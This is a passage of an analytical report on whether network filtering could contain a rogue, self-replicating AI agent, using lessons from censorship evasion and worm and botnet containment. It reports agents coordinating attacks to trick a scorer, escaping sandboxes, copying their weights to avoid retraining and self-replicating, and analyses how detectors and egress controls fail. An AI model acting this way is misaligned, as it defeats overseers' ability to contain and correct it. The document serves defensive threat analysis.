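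Real censors almost always attacked earlier and with less effort, by blocking the website that offered the software, collecting relay addresses the same way users did, or looking for an oddity in the first moments of a connection. Iran, for example, recognised Tor in 2011 by the unusual lifetime of its security certificates. When Tor switched to a less odd but still distinctive lifetime, Iran took another year and a half to spot it. Censors also preferred to miss some forbidden traffic rather than risk blocking permitted traffic.

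Censors have good reason to target the steps of finding and connecting to a tool. Every user has to take them, and they look much the same each time, whereas what people do afterwards varies. A filter that acts on the first packet also doesn't need to store anything about the connection, while one that analyzes whole connections has to keep records of millions of them.

The evidence is biased, though, because it comes mostly from bug reports about one tool, and volunteers can diagnose a crude block much more easily than a subtle one. In several cases, nobody knew how the censor had identified the traffic.

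Most later evidence supports the finding. China's 2021 rule used only the first packet, as do the filters that China and Russia now apply to QUIC. On 30 March 2026, Russia began blocking Snowflake in the same way. According to Lantern's summary of the field reports, connections through standard proxies went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing overnight. The filter matched a distinctive pattern in the opening message, and traffic recorded inside Russia indicated that the censors had not tried to list the proxies' addresses.

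This also shows the limits of having 140,000 proxies. Their changing addresses protect them against address blocklists, but a censor can detect any number of them at once if their traffic shares a pattern. Snowflake kept working because its proxies did not all run the same software. According to the Tor Project (2026), which released a fix on 16 April, the block affected standalone proxies but not those that ran in browsers. The standalone proxies are fewer but can connect to more kinds of home network. Use of the main server was stable in April.

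The claim that censors would rather miss forbidden traffic than block permitted traffic is the part of the finding that has aged worst. Tschantz and colleagues observed that complete shutdowns were rare and lasted days or weeks, and found only two cases of censors using an allowlist. In 2026 Iran was almost entirely offline for nearly three months, and Russia was running an allowlist for mobile internet. Censors may also be using more sophisticated analysis. In May 2023 a user in China reported that the filter was slowing connections according to the size and timing of their packets, but Snowflake's developers could not reproduce this. The reports on Telegram's short-lived proxies do not make clear whether Russia's filters do similar analysis.

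### Tools that failed, and who keeps the others running

Looking only at the tools people still use can make circumvention seem more effective than it is, because those are the tools that survived. VPN Gate, a Japanese volunteer service, attracted more than 5,000 users in China within days of its launch in March 2013. China blocked its website and its central list of relays on the third day, then began checking the list more than once a day to block new relays. Lantern grew from 200 Chinese users to 10,000 in two weeks in late 2013, but soon afterwards only a few could connect.

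Even Snowflake has had long failures. In October 2022 Iran blocked a pattern in the way Snowflake's software contacted its shared host, and Snowflake lost most of its new Iranian users. The fix was a small change in settings that the developers had already written but not switched on. It had to reach people through new versions of the apps, and the number of users recovered only gradually. In Russia, use fell sharply the same month and began to recover only after a fix in February 2023, though the developers are not sure that the flaw they fixed had caused the fall.

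People outside the filtered country did nearly all of this repair work. Volunteers provide the proxies, and a small team maintains the software. Donations pay for one of the two main servers, and the US military research agency DARPA supported part of the work described in the 2024 study. When the other main server failed in August 2025, it was down for eleven days, and some of its users moved to the donation-funded one. The developers also depend on people inside the country, who tell them what has stopped working and test the repairs.

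Companies with no interest in censorship can damage circumvention tools as much as a censor can. In September 2023 a website that Snowflake used as cover moved to a different content delivery network, and users could not find proxies until they updated their software. In March 2024 another network stopped supporting the technique, and Snowflake use immediately fell by about 30 per cent. Censors can also make hosting unaffordable for groups that help people get around censorship. In 2015 attackers working for China's censors flooded GreatFire, an anti-censorship group, with so much traffic that its hosting company charged it $30,000 a day.

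### How much damage will the blocker accept?

This suggests the testable claim that once a tool has lost the features that give it away, the amount of traffic that gets through depends mainly on how much collateral damage the blocker will accept. If a tool still has a distinctive feature, as Snowflake did in March 2026, a censor can block it with almost no collateral damage.

A censor's willingness to disrupt the internet may matter more than its technical skill. Bocovich and colleagues had more trouble evading censorship in Turkmenistan, whose methods they call crude, than in Russia or Iran. Turkmenistan blocked the website that Snowflake used as cover, large ranges of data-centre addresses and a port that video calls commonly need. Snowflake never had more than a few dozen users there, and twice the number fell to zero. The first of these blocks came in October 2021. The developers didn't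 confirm a way around it until August 2022, and by then another block had begun. The government could accept the disruption because it had already sacrificed most of what makes the internet useful. But Turkmenistan also differs from Russia and Iran in its tiny online population and severe punishments, so its blocking methods may not be the only reason Snowflake struggled there.

Iran is a better test because the country, the people and the tool stayed the same while the amount of damage the authorities accepted from blocking changed. Snowflake worked there under heavy filtering, but use fell abruptly when Iran cut almost all outside connections on 28 February 2026. In April the authorities allowed access to a few outside destinations, which was still too little for Snowflake to work. The shutdown largely ended on 26 May, and the number of users on the main server nearly doubled. Filtering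 remained strict, but it had to let through enough ordinary traffic for Snowflake to hide in.

*On Russia's Early Introduction of QUIC SNI Censorship* (Heitmann, Niere et al., 2026) revisits Russia's total block of the QUIC protocol in 2022. QUIC traffic from Russia to Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, fell by 46 per cent within days. Browsers can usually load the same pages over an older protocol, so the damage was modest and the state could do without QUIC for a while. Even so, by July 2023 it had replaced the total block with one that checks the names of sites. This let through harmless QUIC traffic and any forbidden traffic that could pass for it.

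The claim would be wrong if a censor could block a well-disguised tool for months without disrupting ordinary traffic. Russia's current campaign against Telegram proxies comes closest to this. Developers have usually needed weeks or months to work out what a new filter detects and get a fix to users. If Telegram proxies still last only minutes after that much time, and cloud services in Russia still work normally, then better filtering has reduced circumvention without disrupting more ordinary traffic.

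## Does the record of people evading filters carry over to an AI agent?

The argument that filters would fail against a rogue agent often runs by analogy with censorship:

1. People evade the filters that states put in front of them.
2. A rogue agent would be at least as able as those people, and at least as determined.
3. So filters will not hold a rogue agent.

The record of people evading filters carries over to an AI agent only if the agent would face the same kind of filter and need the same things to get past it. A student in Beijing faces a different kind of filter from an agent in a data centre, and needs different things to get past it.

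Even the first premise is only partly true. About half of Instagram's active users in mainland China seem to have given up when the state blocked the app. Those who get through mostly rely on software written by others, relays run by volunteers abroad, and repairs that can take months. They also get past blocklists far more often than allowlists, and Snowflake stopped working in Iran when the authorities cut nearly all outside connections. The record therefore supports only the narrower claim that determined people with outside help can usually get past a blocklist. The agent should be compared with the user, the developer and the volunteer together, because it would have to do the work of all three or find someone to do it.

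### Friction, budgets and refusals

Censorship stops most people by making evasion inconvenient, but an agent doesn't lose patience. A failed attempt just uses some computing time. The consequences of failure may also do little to deter an agent. METR found that during the attack on Hugging Face, agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Some tried to recruit agents with little budget left, since those had the least to lose. People in Turkmenistan can't experiment so freely, because they risk seven years in prison for using a VPN.

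But agents do run out of budget. By the morning of 12 July, many of the runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, and activity against Hugging Face had dropped sharply. The agents had also learned little there that helped them trick the scorer. An agent running on its own hardware would not have that budget limit, so it could probably keep trying for longer than the July agents did.

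Determination also varies with the model and the situation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports tests in which models were told to break into a server and install a copy there. GPT-5.4 refused in 56 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 10 per cent. Qwen3.5-122B, a model with published weights, refused in 62 per cent of its first set of runs, though describing the job as an exercise often overcame a refusal. The paper also cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. These results come from staged tests, but they are evidence against the idea that every agent would constantly try to get past every filter.

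The case for the second premise is strongest on technical skill. A person behind a filter has to wait for a developer to find the next way through, while an agent may be able to find it itself. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* read public security advisories as it ran and exploited three flaws that became known after its model's training ended. OpenAI's agents found a second way out less than 47 hours after the company rebuilt the package store. Snowflake's developers have taken much longer to make some repairs, but they also had to get each one onto thousands of strangers' phones.

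### What 1,200 attempts are worth

About 1,200 agents used the message board in July. Suppose each of 1,200 agents makes one attempt to get through a filter that stops 999 attempts in every 1,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

The weak point in this calculation is the word "independent". Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and they are all testing the same filter, which either has a flaw they can find or doesn't. Suppose instead that only one filter in ten has such a flaw, and that each attempt finds it with a probability of 1 per cent. A single attempt still succeeds one time in 1,000 on average, but the group does much worse:

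| Chance of at least one success | 100 attempts | 1,200 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 9.5% | 70% | over 99.99% |
| One filter in ten has a flaw | 6.3% | 10% | 10% |
| All attempts succeed or fail together | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the middle row, more attempts soon stop helping, because nine in ten filters have no weakness to find. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses a milder version of this effect in models that try test problems repeatedly. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, *k*. But if enough problems are very hard, the average of that chance over many problems can shrink only as a power of *k*, roughly k⁻ᵇ. With *b* at 0.5, it takes a hundred times as many attempts to cut the failures to a tenth. Filters probably vary in the same way, so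 an operator can't use a filter's average success against one attempt to judge how it would hold up against 1,200.

Communication helps agents evade filters. If a filter has 1,000 possible routes and exactly one is open, 1,200 random guesses have a 70 per cent chance of finding it. Agents that keep a shared list of failures are certain to find it by the thousandth try. Once one agent succeeds, the others can also use its method. On 11 July an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data, a second agent reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds dropped other work to use it. Sharing was far from perfect, and the main organiser complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Still, the advantage agents gain from sharing is a good reason to block communication between sandboxes, even when each sandbox looks secure by itself.

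Each attempt also leaves a trace. If attempts are independent and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the filter would stop 999 on average before one got through. If somebody halts the agents after ten blocked attempts, the chance that any has succeeded by then is about 1 per cent. That requires an operator who can tell that the ten attempts are connected and has the authority to stop whatever is making them. A company has that authority over its own sandboxes, but the operator of a border filter does not have it over strangers' computers.

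### Hardware, and the file that has to move

A person can evade a filter with a phone, but an agent needs a machine that can run its model. It also needs a copy running elsewhere to survive a shutdown by its developer.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives the most direct evidence on whether current models can arrange this. In each run, an agent received a single prompt and had to break into a server through a flaw in its website, find a login, copy over a model with its supporting software, and get the copy to answer questions. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU), succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, while Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 per cent. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland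 and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with nobody intervening.

The targets were easy, though. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software and a login stored where the website could reach it, and the prompt named the target. The researchers think that finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step. Their percentages therefore describe what happens after an agent has found a suitable server, and are little guide to how often it would find one.

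Copying a model should be noticeable, but a large transfer reveals an agent only if someone knows that it shouldn't be happening. The larger Qwen model's weights are about 119 gigabytes, which take 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second, and a new copy also causes unusual GPU use. However, companies that work with AI routinely move files of this size, and the agents used several different transfer methods. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the researchers cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion.

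An agent may not have to send the model weights out itself. In a minority of successful runs, the agent worked out that the model was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face without the researchers suggesting it. Opus 4.6 did this most often. Neither Opus nor GPT-5.4 could copy its own weights, which stayed with its developer, so both installed Qwen instead. A cap on outgoing data does not prevent this, because the agent only needs to send a short set of instructions if the receiving machine can download a public model to carry them out. The result would be a different and probably weaker agent pursuing the same task.

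### Smaller models, rented machines and willing people

These limits have loosened quickly. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting up copies and keeping them running. They found that five leading models posed no credible threat of replicating, although they managed many of the components. A year later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* described a worm that spread through a test network using an open model that fits on a single GPU. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the network's 33 machines, and some copies were seven generations removed from the first. The researchers gave the machines common, real vulnerabilities and deliberately left out features that would make the worm harder to detect.

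Hardware may soon become even less of an obstacle. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic on cheap consumer devices such as television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the replication steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

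The details make the threat look less immediate. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the team spread a 26-billion-parameter model over 15 linked boxes, at about $55 each, and that it produced only 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token plan takes 43 minutes to write. GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials, but the devices had a maintenance port open with no password, so the team calls the result an upper bound. Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), also notes that the tests left out some security steps. Very small models can also be unreliable. In Saxton's own trial, a one-billion-parameter model allowed to control three devices at home switched on a garage light that did not exist.

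Cheap hardware also makes an agent more dependent on the network. A model split across 15 boxes has to send data between them for every token it produces. The worm had a similar weakness, because its copies on machines without a GPU sent their queries to infected machines that had one. Cutting those links would leave the weaker machines infected, but the copies on them couldn't plan anything new. Network controls could exploit this dependence, which people with VPNs don't share because they can plan offline. However, someone would have to find the links first, and there may be nobody monitoring the network in a house full of cheap devices.

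Renting a machine is simpler than stealing one if the agent can pay. The self-replication researchers put the price of one suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. It is less clear whether an agent could open and keep an account, because UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used simulated payment processors and cloud providers in RepliBench where it could. A real hosting company can ask for identification and switch the machine off if a payment fails or someone complains. But *The Closing Window* (2026), which looks at how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that nobody monitors, because frontier models are relatively small.

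A person willing to run a copy of the agent would remove most of the remaining obstacles, because they could supply the machine, the electricity and the bank account, and would not want to switch it off. Criminals and state-backed groups have obvious reasons to run self-spreading agents, and others might do it out of curiosity or sympathy. None of these experiments measures how many people would run a copy. In the 2026 incidents, leaked logins and public web tools helped the agents a good deal, without the agents persuading anyone.

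### Could a network pick out an agent's traffic?

If an agent's connections had a recognisable pattern, a filter could block them without knowing their destinations. Encryption hides the words in a message but leaves its size and timing visible. When a chatbot sends its answer one token at a time, the sizes of the packets follow the lengths of the tokens. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised agents on company computers, cites work that used these packet sizes to reconstruct 27 per cent of a chatbot's responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent.

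Other researchers have tried to identify the software itself. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) recorded encrypted traffic from ten language models and calculated 176 statistics for each recording, such as packet lengths, bursts and idle periods. It kept the prompt the same when comparing models, so that differences in subject would not affect the results. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) trained a neural network to recognise which agent a person was using, since an agent that calls tools and reads the results produces a distinctive traffic pattern. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, that system reached an F1 score of 0.866. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false identifications, and a perfect detector scores 1. In a large benchmark of model recognition, balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged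 across the categories, reached 97.7 per cent.

These results concern an eavesdropper watching someone use a known AI service. A classifier trained on ten models only has to tell those ten apart, whereas a rogue agent may run a model nobody has recorded. More importantly, an agent whose weights sit on the same machine as its tools doesn't send its exchanges with the model over the network. It sends only downloads, logins and web requests, much like any other program. The worm's queries to its GPU machines would be a better target for a classifier, but an agent that controls both ends of an exchange can change the size and timing of its messages.

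*Detecting Shadow AI* concludes that this method takes a lot of work even against agents that aren't hiding. It needs a recording point on the path and a separately trained model for each agent and provider, and it gives only a probability, without identifying the program or user responsible. Logs on the computer itself can identify them. One suggested rule flags a program that looks up the address of an AI service and then opens a command line. This rule suits a company whose staff have installed an agent without asking, but a rogue agent might be able to alter the logs.

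### A good detector with a million false alarms

Even an accurate detector at a national border would, like China's rule against random-looking traffic, flag mostly innocent connections. Suppose a billion connections cross the border each day and 1,000 of them are the agent's. Suppose also that the detector catches 99 per cent of the agent's connections and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. That would be excellent by the standards of these studies. The middle column of the table shows the result, and the last column applies the same detector to a laboratory exit that handles 100,000 connections a day.

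| | National border | Laboratory exit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections a day | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Made by the agent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent's connections flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Innocent connections flagged | about 1,000,000 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.1% | 91% |

At the border, about one alert in a thousand is correct. At one minute per alert, checking a day's alerts would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag only one innocent connection in a million.

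This calculation treats every connection separately, which may be too pessimistic. If a billion connections come from ten million machines, the average machine causes one false alarm every ten days, so a single machine with 990 alerts in a day would be easy to spot. The calculation is more accurate if the agent spreads its activity over a thousand machines with one connection each. Real errors also cluster, because a harmless program that resembles the agent will set off the detector every time it runs. The most common such programs would be other AI agents doing what their owners asked.

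Agents could identify themselves to reduce this confusion. Many automated programs already put their name in each web request, and a site can publish a file in which it asks them to stay away from certain pages. Both conventions work only if the program's operator chooses to follow them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a stronger scheme called Web Bot Auth. Under this scheme, a program signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and the site checks the signature against a key that the program's operator has published.

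A signature is very hard to forge, but a rogue agent can leave it out, imitate a person's browser or steal a key, much as the July agents used stolen logins. The scheme would therefore mainly identify agents that aren't rogue. This would still be of some use, because a detector could ignore those agents and a cautious site could refuse automated visitors that don't sign. But as more sites refused them, people with unusual browsers and small developers whose programs had no recognised key would have more trouble.

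### The exit and the border

A laboratory has an easier problem than the table suggests, because it can often use an allowlist instead of a detector. Any attempt to reach a destination that isn't on the list is then a warning. At the border, the same attempt would look like any other visit to an ordinary website.

A laboratory can also tolerate more false alarms than a state can. If it halts a harmless run, it loses some computing time and can start again. Even OpenAI's expensive pause in September mainly affected OpenAI. A state that blocked everything its detector flagged would break a million innocent connections every day, and this collateral damage would push the state to loosen its rules, as it has pushed censors to do. The state could be strict for a short time in an emergency, but an agent that can wait would be well placed to outlast the restrictions.

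The advantage is largest during training and testing, when few connections are legitimate. It shrinks when a developer sells access to a model, because the exit then carries answers to many customers. It disappears when a copy runs on a rented server or a stranger's television box. The operator of the exit there doesn't know what traffic to expect from the copy, so the only controls left are the ones least likely to recognise it.

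## Have networks stopped self-spreading software before?

Network operators have dealt with unwanted programs on other people's machines since 1988, when the first well-known internet worm infected several thousand computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network without human help. A botnet is a group of infected machines that carry out orders from whoever controls them. Both are much simpler than an AI agent, but they provide the closest record of attempts to contain software that copies itself.

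### How an outbreak grows

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code-Red infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours. Operators blocked its traffic by hand on their own routers and firewalls, which protected parts of the internet but did not stop the worm. *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, calculated how quickly and widely operators would have had to block the traffic to stop the worm.

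They borrowed a model from the study of infectious diseases. If *i* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, that share grows at the rate

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here β is the number of new infections that one infected machine causes per second early in the outbreak, when almost every vulnerable machine it reaches is still uninfected. The factor (1 − i) slows the growth later, as the worm increasingly hits machines it already has. Code-Red picked addresses at random, so

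β = rN / 2³²

where *r* is the number of addresses each copy tries per second, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines and 2³², about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible addresses.

Moore and colleagues' simulation sets *r* at 10 and *N* at 360,000. Each infected machine then finds a new victim about every 20 minutes on average, and the number of infections doubles about every 14 minutes. Starting from one machine, the worm needs ten doublings, or 2 hours 18 minutes, to reach a thousand, so a defender who reacts after two hours has fewer than a thousand machines to clean up. By five hours, the worm has infected about nine-tenths of the vulnerable machines, and it is too late to contain it.

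How fast a worm spreads also depends on luck, because a few early infections speed up later ones. After four hours, the worm had infected 55 per cent of the vulnerable machines in the average simulation, but it could infect 80 per cent in an unlucky run. The researchers therefore counted a defence as fully effective only if it kept infections to 1 per cent with 95 per cent certainty after 24 hours, the least time they thought specialists would need to produce and distribute a fix.

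### Blocking addresses or blocking content

The simulation compared two defences. With address blocking, networks drop all traffic from a machine known to be infected. With content filtering, they drop any packet that contains the worm's signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies its code. At first the researchers assumed that every machine on the internet took part and that defenders noticed each infection after the same delay.

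To contain the worm, address blocking had to act within 20 minutes, while content filtering could take up to two hours. The 20 minutes match the average time an infected machine needs to find a victim. The outbreak dies out if defenders isolate each machine before it has infected one other on average, and grows if they are slower. With address blocking, they have to react that quickly to every newly infected machine. Content filtering needs only one signature, because every copy of the worm carries the same code.

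Faster worms leave defenders much less time. If each copy tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had to start address blocking within three minutes, or content filtering within 18, to keep infections to 10 per cent. At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes.

The researchers then dropped the assumption that everyone took part. They placed the machines that Code-Red had infected on a map of the 11,582 networks that made up the internet that morning, and allowed two hours for content filtering to begin. When three-quarters of customer networks filtered their own traffic, the worm could still infect over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the largest internet providers worked far better, because they also carry other networks' traffic. Filtering by the top 20 held the worm to a minority of machines, and filtering by the top 40 held it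 below 5 per cent.

However, the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 per cent against the worm that tried 100 addresses a second, even if they reacted in under a second. Together they covered 98.9 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines. An unblocked infected machine finds a victim about every two minutes. With about one path in 90 open, it still finds one about every three hours, which is often enough to cause a large outbreak in a day. The map is 25 years old, so the exact number of providers may no longer hold, but a small gap in coverage would still let a fast worm keep spreading.

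### Ten minutes in January 2003

The growth model can be checked against Slammer, a worm that began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software, and a whole copy fitted into one 404-byte packet. An infected machine could therefore send out copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second early on and that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines.

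With those two numbers, the formula gives a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a measured time of 8.5 seconds. The formula would match that measurement if about 87,500 machines had been vulnerable, which is plausible because a mistake in Slammer's random number generator hid some infected machines from the researchers' monitors.

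At that speed, address blocking would have needed to isolate each infected machine within about 12 seconds. A perfect signature would have needed to reach every network within about 80 seconds to keep infections to 1 per cent. Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code-Red's infections had taken 37 minutes to double, so the simulated Code-Red spread faster than the real one.

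Within an hour, many sites were filtering Slammer's traffic. This was easy to do because the packets were easy to recognise and used a port that little else of importance needed. But Moore and colleagues concluded that filtering "did nothing to limit the worm's spread", since by then Slammer had infected almost every machine it could. The filters did relieve the overloaded networks, where the worm's traffic had put cash machines out of service and disrupted flights. Moore and colleagues also warn that filtering could have done more harm than the worm if Slammer had used the same port as ordinary websites.

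Slammer was also easy to notice because it never stopped scanning. If it had stopped after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

### Conficker and its 50,000 names a day

Slammer ran without instructions, so there was no command channel to cut. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, depended on its creators for updates and orders. Every day, each infected machine calculated the same list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them. Defenders had to block all 250 names each day, because the creators could reach their machines by registering any one of them.

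Network defenders very nearly stopped Conficker, a self-spreading program. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how Microsoft, antivirus companies, domain registries, academics and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, formed the Conficker Working Group in late January 2009. Researchers had worked out how Conficker generated its daily lists of domain names, so the group could register or block each day's names in advance. It pointed many of the names at its own servers, which recorded every infected machine that contacted them.

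In March the group made two small mistakes, which let Conficker's creators reach some of the machines. They installed a new version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than a hundred top-level domains (endings such as .com), up from eight. It also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other. If the group missed one name in every 10,000, it would have missed about one every 40 days under the old version and five a day under the new one. In April the updated machines began offering fake antivirus software, which almost a million people bought.

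The group still kept the botnet's creators from controlling most of it, and they eventually abandoned it. But nearly a million machines remained infected six years later. In the median country of the 62 that Asghari and colleagues studied, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year, so it took about 18 months to halve. Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn infected customers and clean their machines, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere.

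One possible reason is that providers saw little point in paying to clean up a botnet that no longer did anything. That was probably a mistake, because a machine that still has Conficker is usually open to other infections. Asghari and colleagues found that between 6 and 15 per cent of the addresses infected by a newer botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's records, depending on the period they used for matching. How badly a country suffered in the first place depended largely on its technological development and its rate of software piracy. Piracy matters because people who run unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off the automatic updates that would have protected them.

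### Cutting off orders without removing the infection

Police still mostly attack botnets through their command channels. On 19 March 2026, American investigators seized domain names and virtual servers used by the botnets Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German authorities acted against the people who ran them. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the number of infected devices at more than three million, mostly devices such as web cameras, video recorders and home routers. The operators rented these devices to criminals, who used them to flood websites and networks with traffic. About twenty companies helped with the operation, which aimed to prevent new infections and attacks by disrupting the botnets' communications.

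In May, Canadian police arrested a man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running the Kimwolf botnet, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity. The botnet still came back, and CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a new version that disguises its attacks as traffic from the Chrome browser and gets its commands from the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger with copies on many computers, so there is no single server for police to seize.

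Attack figures for the following months are hard to interpret. Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 attacks of more than a terabit per second in the first half of the year, with about six times as many in the second quarter as in the first. But attackers were relying less on botnets and more on bouncing traffic off other people's servers. The takedown may therefore have hurt the botnets without reducing the number of large attacks.

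Devices infected by the Mozi botnet pass instructions and copies of the program directly to each other, so the botnet has no central server. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent the devices an update that removed the infection. Many people described this as a complete takedown, but *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025, about as many as earlier studies had found in 2019 and 2022.

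Nobody seems to be running Mozi any more, though Mohammed and colleagues think its creators could still revive it. The researchers saw no new versions or instructions during their ten months of measurements, and the newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022. Half of the infections they tracked lasted less than eleven hours, so the program maintains its numbers only by constantly infecting devices, some of them probably for the second or third time. Defenders had cut off Conficker's orders without removing it from infected machines. The Mozi update did remove infections, but it left enough vulnerable devices online for the program to spread again.

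### A worm that makes its own plans

People made all the changes to Conficker and Kimwolf, but the worm tested in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* could change its own approach. Each copy surveyed the network, chose a machine, looked for a way in and, if it succeeded, installed another copy there. At each step a language model proposed a plan, compared it with what had already failed, took an action and summarised the result for next time. The copies shared what they learned and divided the targets among themselves.

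Only 44 per cent of the worm's break-in attempts succeeded, and most of the failures came from faulty code rather than a poor choice of plan. It still gained full control of 23 of the 33 machines on average, because another copy could return to a machine that the first had failed to break into.

Some of the worm's targets had catalogued software flaws. A company can patch these flaws, and a filter can look for known attacks on them. Other targets had more general problems, such as default passwords and careless settings, which differ from machine to machine. The worm did about equally well against both kinds of weakness, with average success rates of 52 and 55 per cent. Closing the one hole that Slammer relied on was enough to protect a machine from it, but an adaptive worm can look for another hole.

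Signatures lose much of their value for a similar reason. Moore and colleagues noted in their quarantine study that a worm could keep changing its code until a filter needed a separate signature for each infected machine. Content filtering would then work no better than address blocking. An adaptive worm comes close to this because it writes its attack to suit each target. It may still behave in recognisable ways. In the experiment, copies regularly made contact over unusual ports and reused passwords on many machines. A company could monitor for both, but a worm designed to hide might do neither.

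Planning also made the worm slow, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. The worm took about five days to spread from one machine to 17, half of the network, which is about four doublings. The last column of the table gives the average time an infected machine needs to infect another. Defenders who cannot use a signature have roughly that long to isolate that machine.

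| Outbreak | Time to double | Time to isolate each machine |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, measured | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code-Red, simulated | 14 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Code-Red, measured | 37 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Adaptive worm, in the laboratory | about 29 hours | about 42 hours |

The bottom row is a rough estimate, because the network was small and the worm's early growth was closer to linear than exponential. The test conditions were also unrealistically favourable to the worm. Every machine had a weakness, none had active defences, every machine could reach every other, and the copies could run their model on an existing pool of GPUs. Dividing a company's network into sections that cannot freely reach each other would slow such a worm. A security team on duty could act within 42 hours, but a company that took ten days to notice an intrusion, the median cited in the self-replication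 tests, could not. Faster hardware and better models will shorten the time available.

The researchers also had to contain the worm. It needed software downloads to install its copies, so they gave it a proxy that served only stored files. They also blocked the proxy and the name-lookup service from sending anything outside the test network. OpenAI's agents got out through the same two kinds of service later that year. The researchers added a cryptographic check to stop the worm from running outside the test network. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, they inspected the machines separately, instead of relying on its logs, to see which ones it had taken over.

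The worm did not spread beyond the laboratory. This is good evidence that careful egress control can contain a self-copying agent, but the test was not a severe one. The worm used a fairly small model from 2025 and had plenty to attack inside the boundary, whereas OpenAI's red-teaming used much stronger models to test the boundary itself.

### Which lessons apply to a large model?

The clearest difference between Slammer and an AI agent is size. The 119-gigabyte Qwen model used in the self-replication tests is nearly 300 million times as large as Slammer. A cap on outbound data would not stop a worm that small, but it can stop an agent from copying a large model to another machine. The cap doesn't help if the receiving machine can download a public model instead.

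Scarce hardware slows an agent's spread by reducing *N*, the number of suitable victims. If only 1% of the machines vulnerable to Code-Red had been able to run it, the simulated worm would have doubled every 23 hours instead of every 14 minutes. That would have given people time to respond by hand. The formula assumes random guessing, though, and an agent could search for machines likely to have the right hardware.

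An agent's ability to change its plan, however, makes it harder to contain. Defenders were ahead of Conficker until its developers lengthened the list of domain names, and the seizures in March worked until Kimwolf's developers moved their command channel. Each change took people weeks or months. OpenAI's agents found a new way out less than two days after the company rebuilt its package store. Botnets with active operators are therefore a better guide to a rogue agent than Slammer is, but defenders should expect much less time between moves.

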